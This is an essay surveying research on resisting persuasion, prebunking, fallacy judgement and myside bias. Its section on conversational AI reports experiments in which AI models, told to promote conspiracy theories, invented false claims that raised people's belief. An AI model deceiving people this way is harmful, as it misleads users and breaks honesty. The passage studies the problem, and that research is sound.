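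Some of this protection is reasonable. A resident who already knows that the handrails hum learns nothing new about the bridge's safety when the campaigner reports it.

### Beliefs nobody had questioned

McGuire thought that a belief nobody disputes is like a person raised in a germ-free room, who looks healthy but has no resistance. In 1961 he and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on health beliefs that nearly every student accepted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. According to Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, at least three-quarters of the students tested marked the top of a 15-point scale for such beliefs.

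Some students worked through a supportive defence, which gave reasons for the belief. Others worked through a refutational defence, which raised objections and refuted them. Two days later they read a strong attack that used the same objections:

| What students had read | Average belief, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 12.62 |
| The attack, with no defence | 6.64 |
| Supportive defence, then the attack | 7.39 |
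| Refutational defence, then the attack | about 10.3 |

The refutational defence prevented about three-fifths of the damage. The supportive defence prevented about an eighth, which was not statistically significant. Before the attack, the supportive defence had looked like the better choice. Students who read it and were not exposed to the attack averaged 14.34.

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) reports the same reversal in a second experiment, with 168 students. Belief averaged 12.44 with no defence and no attack. It was 13.48 after supporting reasons alone and 11.30 after refuted objections alone. After an attack, the first group fell to 10.54, while students who had read refutations of the attack's own objections averaged 12.16. So hearing refuted objections helped the belief withstand attack without strengthening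 it beforehand. A survey taken before the attack would have missed this benefit and might have suggested that the objections had done harm.

Inoculation can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. One of the beliefs in these experiments was that everyone should get a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for healthy people. A student who was well inoculated against objections to this belief in 1961 would have been harder to convince when the advice changed.

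### Objections nobody had refuted

Real opponents don't limit themselves to the objections someone has already answered. In the second experiment, McGuire therefore varied the objections in the attack. On yearly medical check-ups, for example, some students read refutations of the objections that check-ups would swamp medical services and interfere with specialisation among doctors. The attack then used either those objections or two new ones: that check-ups would encourage hypochondria, and that people with symptoms would put off seeing a doctor until their next appointment. Without any defence, belief after an attack averaged 9.94. With a defence beforehand, it was:

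| Defence | Attack with the refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted objections | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Refuted objections and supporting reasons | 11.51 | 11.25 |

On their own, the refutations protected students almost completely against the objections they covered, but not at all against new ones. In this experiment, though, the attack came immediately after the defence. In experiments with a delay of two days or a week, refutations also protected students against new objections. Vinson reports that after a week's delay, belief following an attack averaged 5.73 among students who had read no defence and 8.70 among those who had read refutations of other objections.

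McGuire proposed that the refutations make people realise their belief is vulnerable, so they look for reasons to support it, which takes time. This would also explain why adding supporting reasons helped at once. But there is little direct evidence that students found reasons of their own. In the experiment with a week's delay, inoculated students came up with slightly more arguments against the attack than other students, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

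There is better evidence that students who had read refutations trusted the attack less. Students given no defense rated its arguments about 54 out of 70 for credibility. Those who had read refutations of the same arguments rated them about 45, and those who had read refutations of different arguments rated them almost as low. Distrusting arguments because different ones were refuted is reasonable if both sets come from a source that has been careless, but harder to justify otherwise. Distrust can't be the whole explanation either, because it should have worked without a delay.

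### The evidence since 1961

In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains published a meta-analysis of 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculated people resisted attacks better than people with no defence (d of about 0.43) and better than people who had read only supporting reasons (about 0.22). Refuting objections that were not in the attack worked as well as refuting the ones that were. But a greater sense of threat did not significantly increase resistance, and delaying the attack made no clear difference. Neither result fits McGuire's explanation well. The analysis left out McGuire's own experiments because he had not reported enough statistics.

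Fransen and colleagues have since repeated the 1961 experiment with 679 Dutch students. They used one of the original beliefs, that antibiotics have greatly benefited mankind, and a new one, that it is important to invest in education. The attack came two to seven days after the defence:

| Group | Belief before the attack | Belief after the attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
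| Supporting reasons | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refuted objections | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

Inoculation prevented a little over a third of the fall in belief, less than in the original study. It made a clear difference for education, but on antibiotics the inoculated students did not do significantly better than students with no defence. The attack on antibiotics was more than 60 years old and may no longer have been convincing.

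The method could have made inoculation look more effective than it was, because the researchers dropped 188 students who rated either belief below 10 after the defence. If hearing the refuted objections had led some students to doubt a belief, those students would be missing from the inoculated group. The three groups ended up at similar sizes, though, so this probably didn't happen often.

McGuire warned that his results might not apply to controversial beliefs. People who know that others dispute their view already have a reason to collect support for it, and may prefer not to read about the objections. Which beliefs count as truisms has also changed since 1961. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original beliefs on 56 students, no belief reached an average score of 13, the researchers' minimum for a truism.

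### Mentioning an objection without answering it

Researchers have also studied whether two-sided messages, which bring up the other side's objections, persuade people in the first place. During the Second World War, the US Army wanted soldiers to stop assuming that the war would soon be over. Carl Hovland and colleagues gave some soldiers only the reasons to expect a long war and gave others both sides. The two-sided version worked better on soldiers who initially disagreed and on more educated soldiers. The one-sided version worked better only on less educated soldiers who already agreed.

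In 1999 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments and found that messages that raised objections and refuted them persuaded people slightly more than messages that left objections out. Messages that raised objections without refuting them persuaded people slightly less, except in advertising, where mentioning a drawback did no clear harm.

If the engineer writes, "Some residents have noticed a hum, but the bridge is safe," she gives readers who had never noticed the hum a reason to worry. If she adds that the handrails cause the hum, she removes that reason and shows readers that she isn't hiding anything.

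### Becoming surer by winning an argument

People sometimes become more certain of an opinion after resisting an attack on it. In 2002 the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty asked students to argue against a message that opposed their view. In the first experiment, the researchers used a single message but told some students that its arguments were strong and others that they were weak. The students' opinions hardly differed afterwards, but only those who thought they had resisted strong arguments were more certain than students who had read no message. A second experiment found a similar difference using arguments that really were strong or weak.

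The students seem to have reasoned roughly like someone who trusts a claim because able critics have failed to refute it. But people can misjudge how strong an attack was and how well they answered it.

*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) reports two experiments that make this easy to see. The first involved 241 students who favoured drug tests for people on welfare, and the second 287 students who read about a plan to make students work for their university. Within each experiment everyone read the same message, labelled as either the strongest or the weakest reasons for the other side, and wrote down their thoughts. A computer then pretended to analyse these thoughts and gave everybody 9 out of 10. It told some students that they had refuted the message very well, and others that they had supported their own opinion very well, which psychologists call bolstering.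 Students then rated their certainty out of 9:

| What students thought they had done | Experiment 1: "weak" message | Experiment 1: "strong" message | Experiment 2: "weak" message | Experiment 2: "strong" message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted the message | 6.12 | 7.00 | 6.38 | 6.93 |
| Supported their own opinion | 6.66 | 6.53 | 6.62 | 6.58 |

The label affected only students who thought they had refuted the message. In the second experiment, those who thought they had refuted strong arguments were also more willing to defend their opinion in public or sign a petition. The label and the score were invented, so the extra certainty did not come from how well the students had argued. Students in the bolstering groups had gone back to reasons for their own side, as the believer in Freedonia did, and they were not affected by how strong the attack seemed.

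The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. The article reports the difference between 6.38 and 6.93 as a d of 0.53, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.34. Part of the difference may also come from "weak" messages lowering certainty, since a student who has answered only the weakest reasons may wonder what the strongest ones are. Neither experiment had a group that read no message, so this can't be ruled out.

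People who try to resist a message and fail can also become surer of the view they were resisting. In 2004 Derek Rucker and Petty showed people a strong advertisement for a painkiller, asking some to find fault with it and others just to think about it. Both groups ended up equally favourable to the product, but those who had looked for faults were more certain of their new opinion. They knew they had searched for a flaw and not found one. The engineer could use this by inviting sceptical residents to look for faults in her inspection report, if it is as good as she thinks.

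Greater certainty doesn't always make people less open to other views. Other research suggests that people who feel able to defend their views are more willing to read opposing arguments, and that reading them sometimes changes their minds.

### Games and videos

Refuting objections in advance takes a lot of work if a new false claim appears every week. Many researchers have therefore turned to teaching people the techniques that misleading messages share. They call this prebunking, a word that also covers refuting a particular claim in advance. Short videos explain tricks such as scapegoating or presenting only two choices when there are more. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn how fake news works by producing it and spreading it to build a following. *Go Viral!* does something similar for misinformation about COVID-19.

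Fransen and colleagues think this differs in an important way from what McGuire did. McGuire's students read about a particular belief and became better able to defend it. A player of *Bad News* learns to recognise manipulation, but gets no new reason to think that vaccines are safe. The player may also notice that a message is manipulative and still believe part of it.

### Better judgement or more suspicion

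A more serious objection is that games and videos may just make people suspicious of everything. Someone who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones without having learned anything useful.

Signal detection theory, which engineers first used to study radar operators, separates the two possibilities. Gawronski uses it to distinguish people's ability to tell real news from fake from their general tendency to call news fake. Suppose each headline makes a reader suspicious to some degree, and false headlines make her more suspicious on average. She calls a headline false if her suspicion passes a certain threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she will reject more false headlines and more true ones, although she is no better at telling them apart. If her suspicions of true and false headlines follow bell curves of equal width, four readers might look like this:

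| Reader | False headlines she calls false | True headlines she calls false | Chance that a false headline makes her more suspicious than a true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 29% | 5% | 78% |
| Moderate | 60% | 20% | 78% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 40% | 78% |
| More skilled | 80% | 20% | 88% |

The last column measures discrimination, and it is the same for the first three readers. If an experiment tested only false headlines, a game that turned moderate readers into suspicious ones would appear to have worked very well. Including true headlines helps, but doesn't always prevent this error. If a game turned trusting readers into moderate ones, the gap between the first two percentages would grow from 24 points to 40, even though discrimination hadn't changed. Higham argues that researchers have made this kind of mistake by comparing average ratings of true and false items, and recommends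 a measure equivalent to the last column.

Suspicion does more harm when most of what people read is true. Suppose 95 of the next 100 headlines are true. A moderate reader who becomes suspicious will catch one more false headline but reject 19 more true ones. The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes work by Gawronski and two colleagues which suggests that bias leads people to doubt true information more often than to believe false information. If so, extra suspicion would make the more common mistake even more frequent.

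In 2023 researchers at the University of Southampton reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* in this way. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players call more headlines false but didn't improve their ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed a much larger set of 33 experiments with 37,025 people and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos helped people tell misinformation from reliable information without making them more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a "direct rebuttal" of the earlier reanalysis. Sander van der Linden, one of the researchers on the meta-analysis, helped create *Bad News*, so confirmation from an unconnected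 group would be especially valuable.

The supporting evidence is mixed at best. A separate meta-analysis, which pooled individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people, found that prebunking did not make people better at telling true information from false, but did make them more inclined to judge information false. It grouped inoculation with other treatments, such as media literacy training, which may explain some of the disagreement. The choice of headlines may explain more. If all the false headlines in a test use emotional language and none of the true ones do, a player who has learned to distrust emotional language will seem to have become a better judge, even though many true headlines outside the test are emotional too. Games and videos probably help people spot the techniques they teach, but it is unclear how much that helps with ordinary news.

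### Refuting only the easy targets

Inoculation can also happen by accident, including to people who pride themselves on their reasoning. In *The Cowpox of Doubt*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) worries about people who spend their time refuting creationism, homeopathy and claims that the moon landings were a hoax. He agrees that these beliefs are false, but he thinks that repeatedly refuting them for an audience that was never tempted by them protects that audience against doubt, as cowpox protects against smallpox.

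In his first example, an atheist tells a Christian that Jesus is just a copy of the god Mithras. She looks it up, finds that it isn't true, and takes the next argument against her faith less seriously, even if it is much better. The early experiments support this part of the argument fairly well. Students who had read refutations of some objections found different objections less credible a week later and resisted them better. But those students were defending beliefs they had never heard anyone question, and McGuire doubted that his results would carry over to controversial ones, so a Christian who has argued with atheists for years may react differently.

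Alexander's larger claim is that practising on subjects like homeopathy may teach people bad habits of thought. With homeopathy, a busy person can safely ignore the other side's research and distrust anyone who asks for an open mind, but people who get used to this may come to treat every controversy the same way. They may also become careless, because even sloppy arguments against homeopathy reach the right conclusion. For example, Alexander has often heard people say that no study has ever found homeopathy effective, when dozens have, including large double-blind trials.

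A commenter named Ken Arromdee replied that people who say there is "no evidence" for homeopathy mean that there is no *good* evidence, and that this is an ordinary way to speak. Alexander answered that the flaws in the favourable studies are often subtle, and that a clever homeopath could find equally plausible flaws in the unfavourable ones. Saying "no evidence" therefore makes the question look simpler than it is.

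The mistake he describes is partly a sampling mistake. Suppose a club lists 100 widely mocked claims, ten of which are true. It picks the 30 silliest and refutes them all. Members may conclude that mocked claims are almost always false. But all ten true claims are among the remaining 70, so the chance that a claim picked at random from the list is true has risen from 10% to about 14%.

No experiment described here tests whether refuting absurd claims makes people less willing to question their own side. The research on games comes closest, but it measures suspicion of headlines, and Alexander is mainly worried about people who trust their own side too much. In Tormala and Petty's research, students who knew they had resisted a weak attack did not become more certain, so people who regard moon-hoax claims as an easy target may not gain much confidence from refuting them. The danger is greater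 for people who think they have answered their opponents' best arguments.

Alexander limits his concern to religion and politics, where most people grow up with views that are at least partly wrong but seem obvious to everyone around them. He thinks people are usually right to trust their doctors and climate scientists, and he doesn't expect reading about lizard people to affect how anyone judges a calm debate between two theories in cosmology. Another commenter, blacktrance, suggested that absurd beliefs can still be useful examples if people use them to ask how they would find out that they were making a similar mistake. Researchers could test this by having some people refute moon-hoax claims and others discuss blacktrance's question, then showing everyone a strong objection to one of their own political beliefs.

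## How well people tell good arguments from bad

Refuting a claim does little good if listeners can't tell a sound refutation from a poor one. Researchers have mostly tested this ability on topics people care little about, such as the merits of a Ford, where loyalty is less likely to distort their judgement. To mark answers right or wrong, researchers first have to choose a standard for a good argument.

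### Three standards

Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) explain one standard for judging an argument in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*. The premises should be worth believing (acceptable), bear on the conclusion (relevant) and together give it enough support (sufficient).

The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst instead start from the purpose of a discussion, which they say is to settle a disagreement on its merits. They wrote ten rules for doing this, and they define a fallacy as any move that breaks one. For example, people may not stop each other from stating or doubting a view, and they must defend their own view when asked. Each type of argument also comes with critical questions that a speaker should be able to answer.

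The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford judge an argument by how much its reasons should change the probability a listener assigns to the conclusion. They argue that textbooks are wrong to condemn whole types of argument as fallacies, because two arguments of the same type can differ greatly in strength.

Suppose the mayor says the bridge is safe because Dr Malik, a structural engineer, says so. By the first standard, his premises are acceptable if she is a structural engineer and did say so. They are relevant because structural engineers know about bridges, but they may not be sufficient unless she has inspected this one. By the rules of discussion, the mayor argues fairly if he answers questions about her expertise and independence. He breaks a rule if he says "She's an engineer, so stop asking," even though his premises are the same.

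By the third standard, everything depends on how likely the speaker would be to call the bridge safe if it were safe and if it were not. A listener who starts at 50% might reason like this:

| Who says the bridge is safe | Chance of saying so if it is safe | Chance of saying so if it is unsafe | Listener's credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent engineer who inspected it | 95% | 10% | 90% |
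| An engineer working for the builder | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| A famous footballer | 70% | 70% | 50% |

All three are appeals to authority, but only the first should persuade the listener much. The standards can give different results, as with the builder's engineer, whose word is far from sufficient but is still slight evidence. But probability alone can't explain what is wrong with the mayor telling people to stop asking.

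The philosopher Mizrahi argues that appeals to expert opinion are generally weak because an expert's judgement that something is true doesn't make it significantly more likely. Critics, including Walton, dispute the evidence for this. If arguments are judged by how probable they make their conclusions, checking how often experts in a field turn out to be right would settle the dispute.

Even people using the same standard can disagree about how good an argument is. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 collections of arguments rated for quality, and note that raters in this field generally agree only moderately. A participant who disagrees with a researcher about a borderline argument may therefore be right.

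### Spotting unfair moves

The largest set of experiments on how ordinary people judge fallacies used clear cases. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels ran about 50 experiments on 24 types of fallacy between 1995 and 2008, according to their paper *The extended pragma-dialectical argumentation theory empirically interpreted* (2011). Participants read short dialogues and rated the last reply from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). In one dialogue, one speaker says that a Ford drives better, and the other tells him he doesn't know the first thing about cars.

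*The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* (1998) describes the first of these experiments. It involved 92 Dutch secondary school pupils, none of whom had studied argumentation, and 48 dialogues. In 36 of them, the reply attacked the speaker instead of the speaker's view. These replies averaged 3.75, while the sound replies in the other 12 averaged 5.29. Later experiments covered other fallacies:

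| Fallacy | Average rating | Average for a comparable sound reply |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening violence | 2.04 | 5.64 |
| Treating a lack of disproof as proof | 2.56 | 5.56 |
| Appealing to what most people think | 2.77 | 5.88 |
| Calling the speaker ignorant or stupid | 2.91 | 5.29 |
| Drawing a false analogy | 3.14 | 4.74 |
| Predicting a slippery slope | 3.31 | 5.31 |
| Accusing the speaker of a vested interest | 3.89 | 5.29 |
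| Calling a claim false because its consequences would be bad | 3.92 | 4.39 |
| Replying that the speaker does the same thing | 4.45 | 5.29 |

The difference in reasonableness between sound replies and fallacies was statistically significant in every case except bad consequences. In that case, the sound reply showed that a claim leads to something absurd, and participants didn't find it much more reasonable than the fallacy that resembles it.

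In each of eight repeats, including some in Britain, Germany, Spain and Indonesia, people rated insults the least reasonable kind of personal attack and "you do it too" the most reasonable. The Dutch pupils also judged personal attacks most strictly in a scientific discussion, less strictly in a political debate, and least strictly at the breakfast table. When 56 other pupils predicted how friends or relatives would rate such replies, their predictions were close to their own ratings.

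The pupils' ratings probably reflect more than a dislike of insults. The pupils may have been reacting partly to rudeness, since the personal attacks contained phrases such as "are you out of your mind?", but the sound replies could be just as blunt. One reply to a scientist was that he had already been caught tampering with his results twice, which was fair because he had just called his own integrity impeccable.

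Some of the low ratings may have been mistaken. In one dialogue, a speaker doubts that smoking causes cancer, and the other person replies that the tobacco industry sponsors the speaker's research. Van Eemeren and colleagues count this reply as a fallacy. By the probabilistic standard, it is a good reason to trust the speaker less, just as a listener should give less weight to what the builder's engineer says. A pupil who thought the reply reasonable may have been judging the evidence well.

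### Knowing the criteria and using them

A low rating also doesn't show why someone disliked a reply. When van Eemeren's group asked teenagers to write down their reasons, most gave no answer. For *Laypeople's Evaluation of Arguments* (2017), Schellens, Šorm and colleagues therefore interviewed 108 people, mostly public library visitors. They asked each person to imagine applying to be a minister's speechwriter, a job that requires telling strong arguments from weak ones. Participants made up a strong and a weak argument of one type, ranked several others, and explained their choices.

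Twenty-four participants judged appeals to authority, such as the claim that nuclear energy is the best way to produce power because three famous footballers think so. All 24 mentioned expertise at some point, and 22 mentioned trustworthiness. Thirteen considered whether an opinion was out of date, for example when the authority was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer speaking in the early 1950s. With other types of argument, people asked whether two cases were alike, or whether a cause was big enough to produce the claimed effect. Scholars recommend asking much the same questions.

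Some of the judgements people made in the interviews were also doubtful. A few people rejected an argument for nuclear energy because it cited the chair of Greenpeace in the Netherlands, whose support seemed inconsistent with earlier statements. If the chair had changed sides, that should have made the argument stronger, since an opponent of nuclear energy would be unlikely to praise it without a good reason. People also struggled to make up arguments, and only six of 20 could produce both a strong and a weak argument from cause to effect. Many gave an argument against a measure when asked for a weak argument in favour of it.

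People can mention a criterion in an interview without applying it when they read. In an experiment reported in *Arguing about desirable consequences* (Hoeken, Timmers and Schellens, 2012), 235 people without training rated how far they accepted 30 claims, each supported by an argument from analogy, authority or consequences. The researchers had altered some of the arguments to break one criterion. For most criteria, people were less willing to accept the claim when the argument broke the criterion. According to Schellens and colleagues, citing a source without the right expertise was among the flaws that did not always reduce acceptance, though everyone in the interviews had mentioned expertise. They suggest that the flaws in the experiments may have been too subtle. For example, most people would notice if a footballer were cited as an expert on physics, but they may not notice when a physicist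 is cited on economics.

The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes another test, in which people had to judge how plausible arguments were while ignoring their own knowledge and opinions. Students were right about 70% of the time and professional psychologists about 80%. The psychologists' advantage was especially large in spotting weak arguments.

### Strong arguments and motivated readers

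People sometimes don't try to judge an argument. In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that readers examine arguments carefully only if they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on cues such as the writer's reputation or the number of arguments. They ran the experiment in which students read three or nine arguments for a campus policy.

These studies usually concerned a proposed exam that students would have to pass to graduate. One strong argument for the exam was that grades at Duke University had risen by 31% since it introduced one, compared with 8% at similar universities. Weak arguments were that the exam would increase parents' support or students' anxiety. Some students believed they might have to take the exam themselves, while others believed it would affect only students elsewhere or far in the future. The strength of the arguments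 made more difference to the first group.

Many researchers have since found the same pattern with the same arguments. But in 2016 Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments at about 20 universities, failed to reproduce a version of it. In that version, the more motivated readers were people who generally enjoy thinking. Strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones, but the difference was no larger among those who enjoy thinking. A year later, Petty and two colleagues found the expected pattern using a revised procedure. The pattern therefore seems real, but it depends on details of the method that the theory doesn't specify.

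In 1990 Daniel O'Keefe raised a more basic objection, which he and Sally Jackson took up again in 1995. Petty and Cacioppo had tested their arguments in advance and called an argument strong if people who thought about it carefully had mostly favourable thoughts. O'Keefe wrote that finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers is then rather like saying that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." If researchers didn't find this in an experiment, they would conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments, not that the theory was wrong.

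The result is only partly circular, because the advance test guarantees that strong arguments will appeal to careful readers, but not that their advantage over weak ones will shrink among readers who don't care. So the experiments are good evidence that motivation matters, but poor evidence that motivated people recognise good reasoning.

*A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) addresses the circularity by scoring the 18 original arguments against an independent list of questions, such as whether a result might have another explanation. The strong arguments got favourable answers to 90% of the questions and unfavourable answers to 3%. The weak ones got 71% favourable and 25% unfavourable. The arguments that persuaded people were therefore also better by another standard, as O'Keefe had expected in *Argumentation studies and dual-process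 models of persuasion*.

But the strong arguments also described more appealing outcomes. A student might prefer higher starting salaries to more anxiety without thinking about the evidence for either. To separate the appeal of the outcomes from the quality of the evidence, the 2002 study gave 60 Dutch students texts that claimed the same three benefits for an exam, with either good or bad evidence. In the bad version, grades had risen by 34% at a university with the exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period. The bad version's evidence on starting salaries came from one hotel and catering school, while the good version cited two universities.

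Students found the two versions equally persuasive, even when they expected the exam at their own university the following year. Only 15 students read each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The thoughts students wrote down are better evidence, since only two of the 302 mentioned the flaws. *Arguing about the likelihood of consequences* (Schellens, Hoeken and Šorm, 2014) also cites earlier studies in which people were more sensitive to how desirable a consequence was than to how likely it was.

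The students who missed the tutorials weren't looking for flaws, unlike the would-be speechwriters. The students also had to find each flaw within a longer text instead of comparing arguments side by side. Most people probably know more about what makes an argument good than they apply when they read the newspaper.

### When listeners can't check the facts

All the standards depend on facts that a listener may not be able to check. An argument can be relevant and seem sufficient while its premises are false. AI models make this easier to study because they can produce many plausible factual claims for either side of almost any question.

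Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They told the models which side to argue for and varied the strategy. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people's agreement by 8.3 points out of 100, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Models told to appeal to people's moral values moved it less than models given no strategy.

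People therefore responded most to what looked like evidence, as good judges of arguments should, but that evidence was often wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, after comparing some of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, the figure was 62% when it concentrated on facts, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. Concentrating on facts also raised the number of checkable claims per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and a model that has to produce so many may run out of reliable ones.

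The errors don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Training some models on earlier successful conversations made their claims about 5 percentage points more accurate, with no clear effect on persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion and false claims gave no additional advantage, so true and false claims seem to have persuaded people about equally well.

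Costello and colleagues tested the same problem more directly in 2026, in the experiments where an AI model could lie to promote conspiracy theories. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. Those experiments, with 2,724 Americans, used different versions of GPT-4o:

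| Version of the AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

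When the AI was free to lie, its arguments for the theories raised belief about as much as its arguments against them lowered it. In the first experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories slightly stronger than the arguments against them (4.11 and 3.84 out of 5), and the difference was similar in the second. In an analysis of all four experiments that used a broader measure of how people rated the AI, the difference was reversed. The safest reading is that people's ratings were a poor guide to which side was right.

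Telling the AI to be accurate changed this. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts. When it did promote the theory, it persuaded people less than before. The truth had an advantage here because good arguments for a false theory are hard to find without lying, not because listeners could spot the lies. But the AI could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

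A fourth experiment tested four newer models, all allowed to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points, even though 41% to 89% of their claims in those conversations were false.

These results don't show that people reason badly. Someone who believes 12 relevant facts in favour of a theory should become more confident in it. Her mistake, if she makes one, is trusting the source. Participants had also chosen theories they were unsure about, so they may have known too little to recognise a false statement. There were also signs that the truth could be more convincing. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

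The results limit what a listener can conclude from finding an argument impressive. If a capable AI would produce an equally impressive case whether or not a claim were true, the case has a likelihood ratio of 1 to 1 and should not change her confidence in the claim. The title of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) suggests that this limit will matter more as people get more of their arguments from AI models.

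### Ignoring an argument one can't answer

Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote about homeopathy and the cowpox of doubt, had run into the same problem when reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around disasters that he blamed on the planet Venus. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander recalls that Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct to him. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals.

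Alexander got out of this by reading other writers of the same kind. Each presented seemingly overwhelming evidence for a different theory, with one tracing the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and they couldn't all be right. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors. Psychologists call giving up after repeated failure "learned helplessness", and Alexander thinks it is sometimes wise to give up on judging arguments.

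Alexander's reasoning follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose he would find the case for a theory of ancient history convincing 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. If he thought a theory was 1% likely, finding the case for it convincing should raise his estimate only to 1.2%. A historian with the same starting estimate, who would also be convinced by 95% of true theories but by only 5% of false ones, should go up to 16%. The same argument can therefore be good evidence for one reader and almost worthless to another. Alexander goes slightly too far when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such a theory was right.

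He does this only with notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own judgement on most subjects. But he thinks most people should be more cautious than he is, because a clever politician or swindler could otherwise talk them into anything. He defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, since many such studies turn out to be wrong. He also speculates that some educated people become terrorists because they have never been fooled by an argument and so never learned to distrust one, though he offers no test of this.

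Like inoculation, the habit also protects false beliefs. Alexander points out that in some communities people find it strange to doubt astrology. Someone there who refuses to consider strange ideas will go on believing in astrology, however good the refutation. Alexander also thinks that only people with little or none of the habit can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong, though they are also more likely to fall for Velikovsky.

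One of his readers, a law student, gave an example in which people who distrust their own judgment of arguments could reach opposite conclusions, depending on what they rely on instead. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a law allowing compulsory sterilisation, at a time when many educated people found the arguments for eugenics convincing. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. A judge who refused to be argued into anything strange might have voted with Butler, while one who deferred to prestigious professors, as Alexander did on ancient history, might well have voted with the majority.

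Someone who can't answer an argument doesn't have to accept it or ignore it. A resident who can't follow the campaigner's wind tables can keep thinking the bridge is safe and send the tables to an independent engineer who can check them.

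## How people judge arguments about what they already believe

Suppose the engineer and the campaigner debate in the town hall. People who already think the bridge is unsafe will probably find the campaigner's arguments stronger, and people who think it is safe will probably prefer the engineer's. This tendency is called myside bias, and it also affects the arguments people produce and the evidence they look for. It can leave both groups convinced that their side answered every objection.

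### When the conclusion sounds true

Belief bias is a related mistake, in which people call an argument valid because its conclusion seems true. An argument is valid if the conclusion has to be true whenever the premises are. *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects* gives an example that fails this test:

> All quadrupeds are mammals. All quadrupeds are animals. Therefore, all mammals are animals.

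The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. All kittens are cats and all kittens are young, yet not all cats are young. According to *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, people in an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues accepted invalid arguments about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. They also sometimes rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

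Someone who accepts the argument about mammals may simply be bad at logic. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* describes a test that accounts for this by pairing each misleading argument with one where logic and belief lead to the same answer. A person shows belief bias only if they get the misleading argument wrong and its partner right.

Belief bias occurs even when people have no stake in the conclusion, such as whether mammals are animals. Myside bias requires an opinion people want to defend, and it also affects everyday arguments, which make a conclusion more probable without proving it. The two biases may still have a common cause. One explanation of belief bias, which *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* calls selective scrutiny, is that people accept an argument uncritically if they believe its conclusion and check the reasoning only if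 they don't.

### Harder on the other side

Myside bias seems to work in much the same way, as Edwards and Smith found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (1996). They asked students for their opinions on various issues and, four to six weeks later, had 54 of them rate arguments for and against seven proposals. Each argument had a single premise. One was that the death penalty should be abolished because it risks killing innocent people, and another was that it should be kept because an executed murderer can't commit another crime. Edwards and Smith stressed to the students that a strong argument is one whose conclusion follows from its premise, whether or not the reader agrees with it.

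On five of the seven issues, students with clear opinions rated arguments against their view about half as strong as arguments for it. The arguments themselves can't explain this, because across all the students the two sides received almost the same average rating (3.53 and 3.57 out of 7). On those five issues, students also spent longer reading the arguments they disagreed with.

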